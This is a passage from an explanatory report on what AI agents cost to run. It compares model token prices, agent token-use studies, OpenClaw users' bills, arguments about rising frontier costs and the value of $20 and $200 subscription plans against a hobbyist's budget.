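| GPT-6 Astra | $14.90 | $358 | $10,728 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $5.98 | $144 | $4,306 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $3.98 | $96 | $2,866 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.98 | $72 | $2,146 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $1.99 | $48 | $1,433 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.55 | $13 | $394 | 366 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.15 | $4 | $107 | 1,342 |

For the same tokens, the most expensive model costs a hundred times as much as the cheapest. At these metered rates, a hobbyist with $200 a month could run Astra, OpenAI's best model, for less than half an hour a day, or Luna, its cheapest, nonstop all month with money left over. A budget of $20 a month would buy about 80 minutes of Astra or 134 hours of Luna.

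Some models also cost more for long prompts. Haiku 5.5 costs the same as Luna for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and five times as much for longer ones. The example agent's prompts pass that length halfway through, and the second half accounts for about nine-tenths of its Haiku bill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists double prices for input and cached text above 272,000 input tokens. A history that grows by 2,000 tokens a turn reaches that threshold after 136 turns.

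Besides tokens, Anthropic charges $10 per thousand web searches and $0.08 an hour for optional hosting on its own machines. A month of nonstop hosting costs $57.60, which is small compared with the bill for Opus 5.5 but nearly three times a $20 budget. Running the harness on an old laptop avoids the hosting fee.

The table's main weakness is that it uses the same number of turns and tokens for every model. Models differ in how much they read, how many failed attempts they make and how soon they end a task they haven't finished.

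### How many tokens agents really use

The largest study of agent costs is *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* by Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026). They ran each of eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which are real software bugs. All the models used the OpenHands harness, which sent the full history back on every turn.

On average, fixing a bug took about 3,500 times as many tokens as answering a single coding question without tools, and 1,200 times as many as a chat about code. Most of the extra tokens were input. The multiple depends heavily on the comparison, so agents in general don't necessarily use thousands of times more tokens than chatbots. Ali and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a system of several agents fifteen times as many. A long conversation uses many more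 tokens than one short question, and many agent jobs are much smaller than repairing an unfamiliar program.

On the same tasks, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5. The ranking was much the same on the 230 tasks that every model solved, so the difference wasn't simply due to some models attempting harder problems. The models that used more tokens opened and edited more files. In three of the models, about half of those actions were repeats on a file the model had already opened or edited.

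Spending more also didn't reliably get the job done. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four attempts at each task by cost, the success rate rose a little from the cheapest attempt to the next and then levelled off. The expensive attempts involved much more repeated viewing and editing. On 100 tasks that no model solved, the models generally used more tokens than on the tasks they all solved, and Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. Bai and colleagues suspect that the models keep trying because they can't recognise when a task is hopeless. If so, a user who leaves an agent running on an impossible job overnight will keep paying until the budget runs out or a limit in the harness stops it.

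### Why the same job costs different amounts

In the same experiment, the most expensive of the four attempts at a task typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, but sometimes up to 30 times as many. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, measured the variation more closely by repeating fewer tasks more often. He took five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, described each in twelve ways, and ran Kimi K3 on every description fifteen times at each of three effort settings, for 2,700 runs.

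With the task, description and effort all held fixed, the cost of a run typically varied by a factor of 1.34. If costs roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of runs fall within that factor of the median. The most expensive of four such runs would usually cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the twofold gap that Bai and colleagues saw. Ordinary luck can therefore explain a twofold difference, but a 30-fold difference probably means that a run went badly wrong.

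Smékal mainly studied how the instructions affect spending. His fullest descriptions had eight sections, including test cases and requirements. Cutting one down to a heading and a short account of what the user wanted raised spending by 29.7% on average and by 115% on the worst task. But with the model set to low effort, pasting in the raw error output without explanation was the cheapest realistic approach on four of the five tasks. Concrete detail about what must work seems to reduce spending, even when it is untidy.

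The effort setting mattered much more. Kimi K3 cost about 12 cents a run at low effort and 56 cents at maximum, and it solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time. Leaving it on the highest setting for such easy work could therefore cost nearly five times as much, while vague instructions might add a third. Both effects are small beside the hundredfold range in prices between models. The five tasks were all bug fixes with a clear test of success, so they can't show what happens when someone tells an agent to clear the stock by the end of the month.

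The choice of harness also changes the bill. Ali and colleagues, who work for the business software company Writer, ran 22 office tasks on six models, first with the company's old harness and then with its new one. The average cost fell from 21 to 12 cents a task, while the quality score stayed about the same (0.78 before and 0.81 after). The cost fell for every model, by 33% to 61%. By comparison, under the old harness, switching from the most expensive of the six models to the cheapest saved 36%.

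Writer was testing its own product against a predecessor it had already decided to replace, so a result in the new product's favor is unsurprising. The token counts are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Writer reports 14,200 tokens per task for the old harness, which resent a 49-kilobyte set of instructions on every turn. That much text is roughly 12,000 tokens, so two turns would already exceed the total. The reported costs also work out to nearly $15 per million tokens, which is far too high for work that the paper describes as almost all input. The count probably leaves out much of the repeated text. The saving in dollars is more believable, and it fits the caching arithmetic, in which the same model on the same job can cost several times more in a poorly designed harness.

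Which tokens account for most of the cost also depends on the model's prices. Bai and colleagues found that reading cached text was the largest part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's bill at every stage of the work, even though each cached token is very cheap. In Smékal's runs, output was under 3% of the tokens but 51% of the cost, because 96% of the input was billed at Kimi K3's price for cached text. In the Opus 5.5 example, repeated text accounts for half of the bill and output for a quarter. As cached text gets cheaper, the cost of a task should depend less on the length of the history and more on how much the model writes.

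All this makes an agent's bill hard to forecast. When Bai and colleagues had models estimate their own token use in advance, the best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, and the estimates were consistently too low. Smékal got better predictions from a single trial run, which cost 11 cents. It let him predict the cost of the same task under other descriptions and effort settings with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% when he used only data from the other four tasks. A trial run helps with a task that someone will repeat many times, but it isn't much use for a job that an agent does once.

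### What OpenClaw users pay

OpenClaw is the closest thing to the lens seller's agent that many people run. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, then renamed it twice the following January after Anthropic objected that the name sounded like Claude. It is a free, open-source harness that works with models from several companies. United Nations University describes it as a program that runs constantly in the background on the user's own machine and can read files, browse the web, send emails and run commands. Users give it instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports an estimate of more than 135,000 copies running by April 2026.

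OpenClaw can use a lot of tokens because it stays on, checks at regular intervals whether anything needs doing, and includes a long memory of its user in each new session. Many users first learned what this cost in April 2026, when Anthropic stopped letting them run it on flat-rate subscriptions and moved them to metered prices.

An analyst at the research firm Forrester used OpenClaw for coding, reviewing documents, reorganising files and summarising large archives. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* puts the cost at $25 to $50 a day and calls it unacceptable, though the analyst admits to being a demanding user. The analyst first considered hardware, but the alternative that worked was sending the same requests through OpenRouter to Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model. This cut the cost about twentyfold. The analyst kept a Claude subscription for serious coding.

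Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* reports spending over $400 on Claude in a week. It attributes the bill to the long memory and to the way OpenClaw starts several helper agents at once.

An agent can run up a bill just by checking for work. Notebookcheck describes an OpenClaw user whose agent checked for pending tasks every 30 minutes and sent about 120,000 tokens of history each time. Each check cost $0.75, so about 25 checks cost $18.75 overnight. That is $6.25 per million tokens, the price Anthropic charges to store text in the five-minute cache on models with an input price of $5 per million. The user was probably paying extra at each check to store a history that would expire before the next one. Storing it for an hour, or having a cheap model do the checking with a short prompt, would have avoided much of the cost.

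Software teams have reported much larger bills. Pike's *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* describes a startup that found it was spending $10,000 a week, realised that this would pay for a good engineer, and cut the figure sharply within days while keeping most of its pace. Steinberger, who joined OpenAI in February 2026, posted a screenshot of a 30-day bill for $1,305,088.81, which OpenAI pays. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*, the bill covered 603 billion tokens and 7.6 million requests by about 100 copies of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which three people were using to work on OpenClaw.

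The table projects each of these costs over 30 days and compares it with a hobbyist's budget of $200 a month.

| Agents | Stated cost | Cost over 30 days | Months of a $200 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester analyst's OpenClaw on Kimi 2.5 | About a twentieth of the cost on Claude | $38 to $75 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Forrester analyst's OpenClaw on Claude | $25 to $50 a day | $750 to $1,500 | 3.8 to 7.5 |
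| OpenClaw's idle checks alone | $0.75 every half hour | $1,080 | 5.4 |
| Hugging Face author's OpenClaw | Over $400 a week | Over $1,700 | Over 8.5 |
| One of Steinberger's Codex agents, on average | About $435 a day | About $13,000 | 65 |
| Pike's startup | $10,000 a week | About $42,900 | 214 |
| Steinberger's whole account | $1.3 million in 30 days | $1.3 million | 6,525 |

At $200 a month, it would take 544 years to pay Steinberger's bill, but a hobbyist can still use his usage figures as a rough check on the speed assumed earlier. If all 100 agents ran the whole time, each made about 106 requests an hour, close to the assumed 100 turns. The average request used about 79,000 tokens, compared with 101,500 in the worked example. The average cost per agent was $13,000 a month, fairly close to the table's $10,728 for GPT-6 Astra, though the top model on his dashboard was the older GPT-5.5.

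The personal OpenClaw bills are lower than the cost of running a leading model nonstop, presumably because a personal assistant spends most of the day waiting. They also come from people who were surprised or annoyed enough to write about them, so the typical owner may well have paid less. The switch to Kimi 2.5 matters most for a small budget, because it cut the same assistant's bill from several times what a hobbyist could afford to well under $200 a month, although the analyst doesn't report how much worse the assistant became.

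### The agent that costs $5,000 a day

Press reports often give a far higher price for OpenClaw. On the day Anthropic's change took effect, The Next Web reported that running one copy for a full day cost $1,000 to $5,000, but gave no source. AiNews' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Subscriptions for Agent Tools as AI Pricing Changes*, which lists a VentureBeat article among its sources, attributes the same range to Aakash Gupta, who commented on the change on X. AiNews calls him a growth marketer, and Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) calls him an AI product manager. Neither job suggests he had access to Anthropic's accounts or a large sample of users' bills.

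AiNews gives no model, token count or description of the work behind the number. The article later repeats the range without Gupta's name and calls it the "true compute cost" of such agents. That is a second mistake, because the price Anthropic charges for tokens includes whatever profit it makes on them.

The Next Web's other figures don't fit the range either. It reports that heavy users were paying less than a fifth of what their usage would cost at metered rates. On a $200 plan, a fivefold gap means $1,000 of usage a month, about a thirtieth of what $1,000 a day would total. The largest increase it mentions, fifty times the previous outlay, would raise that user's bill to $10,000 a month, or $333 a day. At its estimate of $0.50 to $2.00 per task, an agent would have to finish between 500 and 2,000 tasks a day to cost even $1,000 a day.

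Somebody could spend that much. Without caching, the worked example on Opus 5.5 costs $994 for a day of nonstop use, and running several helper agents at once would multiply that. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said that outside harnesses weren't designed to use the cache well, and he submitted changes to OpenClaw to improve this. AiNews takes his remark to mean that OpenClaw bypassed caching altogether, but the $6.25 rate in Notebookcheck's example makes that doubtful. Pike also recalls the company StrongDM recommending at least $1,000 a day per engineer, but that was advice to professional software teams about what they should spend.

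First-hand reports support a figure far below $1,000 to $5,000 a day for running one person's OpenClaw on a leading model in early 2026. Most report $25 to $60 a day. The highest figure is from the German computer magazine *c't*, which spent over $100 in one day of testing, according to Notebookcheck. At $25 to $100 a day, a month of use would cost about 4 to 15 times a $200 monthly budget, compared with 150 to 750 times at $1,000 to $5,000 a day. Using the higher range would make a hobbyist seem priced out for many years longer than the evidence supports.

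## Does the most capable AI cost more to run each year?

The lens seller can't work out what he would pay to always have the best agent on the market from the falling price of a given level of capability. The newest capability can become more expensive while older ones get cheaper, as in the example of the bug fix and the small program. It is less clear how much more expensive the newest capability has become.

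### The cost of a record score

Data from Gundlach and colleagues show that the price of reaching a fixed score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, but the cost of testing the highest-scoring model at each date has risen. On GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and the mock AIME, that cost rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The questions stayed the same, so the extra spending went toward answering them better. In one very expensive case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

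The range of 3 to 18 comes from only seven record holders on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other tests. The data also come from a period when companies were introducing reasoning models, a change they can only make once.

To see how much of the progress went with higher spending, the team compared two regressions:

logit(score) = α + β · t + error

logit(score) = α + β′ · t + γ · log(price of the test) + error

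Here β is the yearly improvement in scores, and β′ is the improvement with the cost of the test held constant. For the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, β was 1.30 and β′ was 0.68. At those rates, a score of 50% would rise to 79% in a year if spending followed its usual trend, but to only 66% if spending stayed the same. The claim that higher spending accompanied about half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond is based on this difference.

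The link was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where record scores rose only 12% faster than cost-adjusted scores, and on AIME, where they rose 14% faster. SWE-bench resembles an agent's work, so this is weak evidence against the idea that better agents will always need bigger budgets, though the sample is small. The GPQA result is also less solid than it sounds, because adding price to the regression for the seven record holders alone left the yearly improvement unchanged at 1.00.

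Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, raised scores on AIME and SWE-bench without directly raising running costs. Toby Ord thinks the gains from this training come largely from models making good use of longer outputs, which add to the cost of every run. He has also tried to estimate how this affects the cost of agents.

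### Ord's hourly rate

METR measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. Horizons have grown exponentially for years, and people often extend the trend to predict when agents will handle a day's or a month's work.

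In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord objects that the trend leaves out the cost of running the models. Over about seven years, model size grew about 4,000-fold, and the number of tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains offset some of the added cost, but he worries that the longest horizons, like Formula 1 cars, are coming to show what engineers can build rather than what people can afford.

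His measure is an hourly rate, calculated by dividing the cost of a task at the model's time horizon by the length of that horizon. If horizons triple in a year and the cost of such a task also triples, the rate stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, agents become less competitive with people.

METR couldn't simply give him the costs. It lets each model keep spending until its performance levels off, and sometimes continues long after that, so its total spending can be far more than the model needed. Ord instead used a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which shows the horizon each model reaches at different levels of spending per task. If h(c) is the horizon a model reaches for c dollars, then

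hourly rate = c / h(c)

At first, an extra 1% of spending lengthens the horizon by more than 1%, so the hourly rate falls. The rate starts to rise once an extra 1% lengthens the horizon by less than 1%. Ord calls the point where the rate is lowest the "sweet spot". He puts the saturation point where a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1%, though he admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

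At their sweet spots, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near their limits, they cost much more. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its final plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. The longer task cost about 25 times as much for less than three times the work. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it failed half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the engineer's rate.

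Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates, even at their sweet spots. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, real use of agents will fall further and further behind METR's trend.

He acknowledges that the data are shaky. METR had estimated the costs of the OpenAI models from the price of o1, an older model, so the figures for o3 and GPT-5 could be several times too high. Some models didn't submit answers until they had nearly used up their allowance, which caused odd upticks at the ends of their curves. He had only a handful of models and compared cost with horizon length rather than release date, so he didn't plot a trend over time. A second METR chart, which uses tokens instead of dollars, shows the same link between cost and horizon but puts the OpenAI models closer to the rest.

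The $350 figure has another problem. Each point on METR's curve shows what a model can do with a spending cap on each task, and many successful runs finish well below that cap. A few successes on very long tasks can use most of the cap and raise the horizon, and Ord then divides the whole cap by the horizon, which is shorter than those tasks. His rates probably overstate the cost of an ordinary job, though the curves do flatten.

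### Does the high price last?

Jean-Stanislas Denain, who replied to Ord for Epoch AI in February 2026, points out that every model in the comparison was state of the art when it came out. A chart of such models shows what each new ability costs when it first appears, but not how cheap it becomes once smaller models have it too.

Denain's example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort used about 5 million to get the same score. Each of its tokens cost about three times as much, so the cost of reaching that score fell roughly threefold in eight months. That is about fivefold a year, at the low end of his overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold.

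Denain warns that the fall in prices might slow. Some models may be too small for general agent work, however well a developer trains them. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A cheap model might match an expensive one on FrontierMath and still run the lens shop badly when a customer asks for something unusual. The price of a given agent ability may then fall more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score.

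### Bigger bills for bigger jobs

An agent can cost more to run because it has become wasteful or just because it is doing more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates these causes by comparing an agent's cost with a person's cost for the same task.

Suppose one model does a one-hour job for $6 and its successor does a four-hour job for $24. The bill has quadrupled, but at Ord's rate of $120 an hour for an engineer, both agents cost 5% of what a person would. Now suppose the successor instead needs $60 for a two-hour job. The agent's cost has risen from 5% to 25% of the person's, and a few more increases like that would make the person cheaper. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, uses the term "inference scaling" only for the second case. A developer can keep making gains of the first kind without making agents more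 expensive than people.

The group suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind. It thinks some results, such as AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably did depend on spending much more relative to what a person would cost. This is an informed guess, because the group's charts use invented data.

Longer tasks can't explain the rise that Gundlach and colleagues measured, because the time a person needs to answer a GPQA question hasn't changed. Longer tasks also can't explain why GPT-5's hourly rate rose about ninefold between 45-minute and two-hour tasks. They could explain why the total cost of running a frontier agent keeps rising from one generation to the next, although that rise is the part of Ord's argument with the least data.

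Some newer evidence supports the shape of Ord's curves. METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which a person becomes better value than an agent. METR first tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The measure includes the computing cost of experiments as well as the agent's tokens. According to the AI news site The Decoder, METR had already seen agents beat people on simple, cheap tasks and then fall behind as budgets grew. This is consistent with Ord's account of what happens to a single model as spending rises, but it doesn't show that each new generation costs more per hour.

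*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gains between model generations mainly to models completing more tasks, and more reliably, and less to greater efficiency. In a study of simulated cyberattacks that METR also quotes, newer models used fewer tokens and got further. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish a model's performance at a range of spending levels, because a single score doesn't show how much was spent to achieve it. The cost of "the frontier" likewise depends on the level of performance somebody wants.

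### Flagship prices in 2026

List prices are more recent than Ord's chart, though they cover tokens and not finished tasks. These are the prices per million tokens of some of OpenAI's successive flagships:

| Model | On sale by | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 | $10 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 | $14 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | $2.50 | $15 |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | $5 | $30 |
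| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |

The first three prices are from UsagePricing, an unofficial tracker, and the fourth is from OpenAI's *API Pricing*. CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud bills, gives GPT-6 Astra's price and says it was 2.5 times the promotional rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. The last price is from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

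Whether OpenAI's best model has become more expensive per token depends on the starting point. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, input became eight times as expensive and output five times as expensive in 13 months, but GPT-5 was unusually cheap. At three input tokens for every output token, GPT-5 cost $3.44 per million tokens and GPT-6 Astra cost $20, compared with $37.50 for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's best model therefore cost about half as much per token in September 2026 as in March 2023.

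The price of cached text matters more for agents. The hundred-turn run that cost $14.90 on GPT-6 Astra would have cost about $3.73 on GPT-5.4 and $7.45 on GPT-5.5. On GPT-6.2 Astra it would cost about $7.96, if OpenAI still charges 25% more than the input price to store text. Most of the saving over GPT-6 Astra comes from a 60% cut in the price of reading cached text, since headline prices fell by only 20%. These figures assume that every model uses the same number of tokens.

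Anthropic's prices rose less steeply. Its flagship Opus 4.5 launched at $5 per million tokens for input and $25 for output, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025). Fable 5 launched the following June at $10 and $50, twice the price of Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that a full run of Artificial Analysis's index cost $9,940 with Fable 5 and $4,970 with Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher. The total cost doubled along with the token price, so the two models must have used about the same number of tokens. Fable 5.2 then lowered the price to $8 and $40, as TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports. Anthropic's best generally available model was then 1.6 times as expensive per token as its counterpart a year earlier.

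### Nearly the best, for much less

Few jobs need the most capable model. Opus 5.5 costs two-fifths as much per token as Fable 5.1 did, and it scored higher on FrontierCode 2.0, a difficult coding benchmark. Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* gives Anthropic's figures as 45.5% for Opus 5.5, 32.4% for Fable 5.1 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 then took the lead with 49.1%. Anthropic was reporting on its own models, and on only one benchmark, but Opus 5.5's lead over Fable 5.1 is large.

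OpenAI makes a similar claim for GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs $2 for input and $10 for output. On FrontierCode 2.0, it came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost. The two are further apart on the broader Artificial Analysis index. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports these results, with each model at its highest reasoning setting:

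| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | 57 | $1.01 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 62 | $4.00 |

Sol matched the September flagship for about a sixth of the cost, eleven weeks after that flagship's release. This is the clearest case of an existing capability getting cheaper, because an outside company ran the test and counted the cost of whole tasks. OpenAI's best model also became cheaper per task while its score rose, the opposite of what a 3- to 18-fold yearly rise in cost would suggest. Still, the comparison covers only two models from one company over eleven weeks, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads the index with 65.

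Fable 5.2 may be far more expensive to use than GPT-6.2 Astra, although their list prices are the same. OpenAI reports that Astra beat Fable by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost. Mynavi News adds that Fable's result leaves out nine tasks that switched to a fallback model. On a set of legal assignments, Astra cost about a sixth as much as Fable. A rival's figures for Fable deserve some suspicion, but because the list prices are equal, even the sixfold gap must come mostly from how many tokens each model uses and how much of its input is cached.

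A model with a low token price can still be expensive per task, as Google's Gemini 4 Argon shows. Under30CEO's *Gemini API Pricing*, citing Artificial Analysis, puts Argon at $1.99 a task at its introductory rate, GPT-6 Astra at $3.26 and GPT-6.1 Sol at $0.72. Argon wrote about 62,000 tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for Astra. At its standard price, Argon would cost $3.98 a task, more than Astra, even though each token costs two-fifths as much. Sol cost less than a quarter as much as Astra, but that alone doesn't show that it is nearly as capable.

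GPT-6 Astra costs $3.26 per task here and $6.24 in the table. Its list price hadn't changed, so the difference must come from the tasks or the settings. Costs per task are therefore comparable only within one edition of a test, and figures from different editions can't be combined into a yearly trend.

Some of the low prices are also temporary. Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60 on the index and costs $2 for input and $10 for output. Business Today's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon now available* reports that both prices double on 1 December 2026. A hobbyist who chooses a model for an agent based on its introductory price may have to switch models later to keep the bill down.

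### What stays fixed and what grows

Neither Ord nor Gundlach and colleagues dispute that a fixed task gets cheaper. The cost of a record score on an unchanged test rose steeply until November 2025, but the 2026 figures are too incomplete to show whether it is still rising. The total cost of the longest task an agent can finish will tend to rise, because longer tasks use more tokens. It is unclear whether each hour of that work also costs more every year, because Ord's evidence covers only a few old models with partly estimated prices.

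An employer can be content with an agent that costs a steady 5% of a person's wage. The lens seller has no wage bill to compare that cost with, and his budget is $200 a month. At $120 an hour, a day of an engineer's work costs $960, and an agent at 5% of that would cost him $48. A 160-hour month of work costs $19,200, so the agent would cost $960, nearly five months of his budget for a single job. If the price of that job then fell to a fifth in a year, he could buy it for $192.

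## What do $20 and $200 a month buy from the large AI companies?

Those prices apply to people who pay by the token, and the lens seller probably doesn't. *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) describes subscriptions as still the main way consumers and small businesses pay for AI. A subscriber who uses the whole allowance gets far more work than the same money would buy at list prices. How much more depends on the companies' rules, which changed many times in 2026.

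### How a flat-rate plan works

A flat-rate plan gives the subscriber a limited amount of use for a fixed monthly fee. Anthropic's cheapest paid plan, Claude Pro, costs $20 a month. Anthropic's *What is the Pro plan?* lists a usage limit that resets every five hours and another that resets every week. The weekly limit caps total use, and the five-hour limit keeps a subscriber from using the whole week's allowance at once. OpenAI's $20 plan, ChatGPT Plus, works much the same way.

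Subscribers see their usage as a percentage of their plan's limit, not as a count of tokens. Stronger models and longer jobs use up the limit faster. At 100%, a subscriber's agent stops until the next reset, unless the subscriber has agreed to pay for more.

Subscribers can easily agree to pay for more than the monthly fee covers, so a plan does less to limit a careless person's spending. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains how to switch on "usage credits", which bill any further work at list prices. A subscriber can set a monthly cap, but he can also choose "unlimited" and have Anthropic top up his balance automatically. With those settings, an agent stuck in a loop on Opus 5.5 could add about $96 a day to his bill. His spending has a firm limit only if he leaves the credits off or caps them.

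The companies can offer generous allowances because most people don't use them up. But an agent can keep running while its user sleeps. When Anthropic announced weekly limits in July 2025, it said that some customers ran its coding agent around the clock and that one had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage" on a $200 plan (quoted in Willison, 2025). If that means dollars at list prices, the customer used roughly a hundred times what they paid for. Anthropic expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

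### How much a plan held in June 2026

SemiAnalysis, the research firm that Megalaa and colleagues work for, measured how much use the plans allow in June 2026. Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* reports that the firm bought every paid tier from OpenAI and Anthropic and ran long coding tasks on each until it hit the weekly cap. It then calculated what the tokens would have cost at list prices. According to TechSpot, SemiAnalysis found that a fully used $200 plan could provide roughly $8,000 of tokens a month from Anthropic and as much as $14,000 from OpenAI. Many people had believed the limit was about $2,000.

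Dividing these sums by the cost of the hundred-turn run from earlier gives hours of use, at one run an hour. On Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, both current in June, that run would have cost about $7.45 at list prices, assuming cached text cost a tenth as much as ordinary input. The companies advertised their $200 plans as 20 times the size of their $20 plans. If that was also true of the weekly allowance, the $20 plans included a twentieth as much use per week.

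| Plan in June 2026 | Tokens a month, at list prices | Discount | Hours of agent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, $200 | $14,000 | 70-fold | 1,880 |
| Claude, $200 | $8,000 | 40-fold | 1,070 |
| ChatGPT, $20 | $700 (inferred) | 35-fold | 94 |
| Claude, $20 | $400 (inferred) | 20-fold | 54 |
| No plan, $200 at list prices | $200 | None | 27 |

On these figures, a hobbyist with the $200 Claude plan could have kept one strong agent running for all 720 hours of a month, with enough left for about half of another. Without the plan, the same $200 would have bought less than an hour a day. A $20 plan would have covered 54 hours a month, or nearly two hours a day, which is too little for a full-time agent but enough to handle a small shop's correspondence.

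A discount of this size does the work of years of falling prices. If s is the value of a plan at list prices divided by its fee, the affordability lag becomes

L = log(P / (s · B)) / log(k)

with P (now at list prices), B and k as before. The discount takes log(s) / log(k) years off the wait. A 40-fold discount is therefore worth 1.6 years if prices fall tenfold a year, 2.3 years at the central estimate of fivefold, and 3.4 years at the cautious threefold. Unlike a better algorithm, though, a company can withdraw it overnight.

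The $8,000 is a maximum. Unused weekly allowance doesn't carry over, and most subscribers never approach the cap. The figure is also calculated at list prices, and tbreak rightly warns against reading it as the provider's cost. Still, Anthropic would lose money on a customer who used the full $8,000 unless serving those tokens cost it 2.5% of the list price or less. That seems unlikely, so Anthropic almost certainly loses money on its heaviest users.

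Megalaa and colleagues roughly estimate that subscriptions bring in 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take up over 40% of the computing power it uses for inference. If so, its other customers pay at least six times as much for the same computing power. Six times is far less than 40 times, presumably because the typical subscriber doesn't use most of the allowance.

### The October test

For the October test, SemiAnalysis sent repeated requests designed to use almost entirely one type of token, such as output or cached input, instead of running ordinary coding jobs, and watched how far the meter moved. If, to use invented numbers, 2 million output tokens moved the weekly meter by 4%, the week's allowance would be 50 million output tokens, worth $1,000 at $20 per million. By repeating this for each model and type of token, SemiAnalysis can calculate how much of the allowance any mixture of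 work would use.

Megalaa and colleagues conclude that no plan has a single dollar value. Each company counts usage against a plan at rates that differ from its list prices, so a plan can be a bargain for one model and ordinary value for another. OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT Plus seem to support this. Its *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex*, which predates the GPT-6.2 models, gives the number of messages a subscriber can expect to send in five hours. The last column below uses the same list prices as the hundred-turn run.

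| Model | Messages in five hours | Messages, compared with Astra | Runs per dollar at list prices, compared with Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 to 45 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 15 to 150 | About 3 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 350 to 3,000 | About 70 | About 100 |

If messages to the three models are about equally long, a Plus subscriber gets the biggest discount on Astra, the most expensive model. This weakens the budget argument, because being able to afford the strongest agent then depends most on the subsidy. But people may well give Astra longer jobs than they give Luna, in which case the comparison wouldn't hold.

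The ranking reversed between June and October. In June, OpenAI's $200 plan included 1.75 times as much usage as Anthropic's. By 5 October, Megalaa and colleagues put the value of Anthropic's subscriptions at more than five times that of OpenAI's. Taken at face value, the two companies' relative value shifted nearly ninefold in four months. If prices fell fivefold a year, a change that large would take about 16 months. Part of the shift may come from the new method and new models. OpenAI had also just halved the usage in its $200 plan, which explains a factor of two.

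These are the best public measurements, but SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest because it sells access to a dashboard that tracks the limits. Its October figures also go out of date quickly, because the companies can change without notice how fast a model uses up a subscriber's limit.

### Allowances in hours

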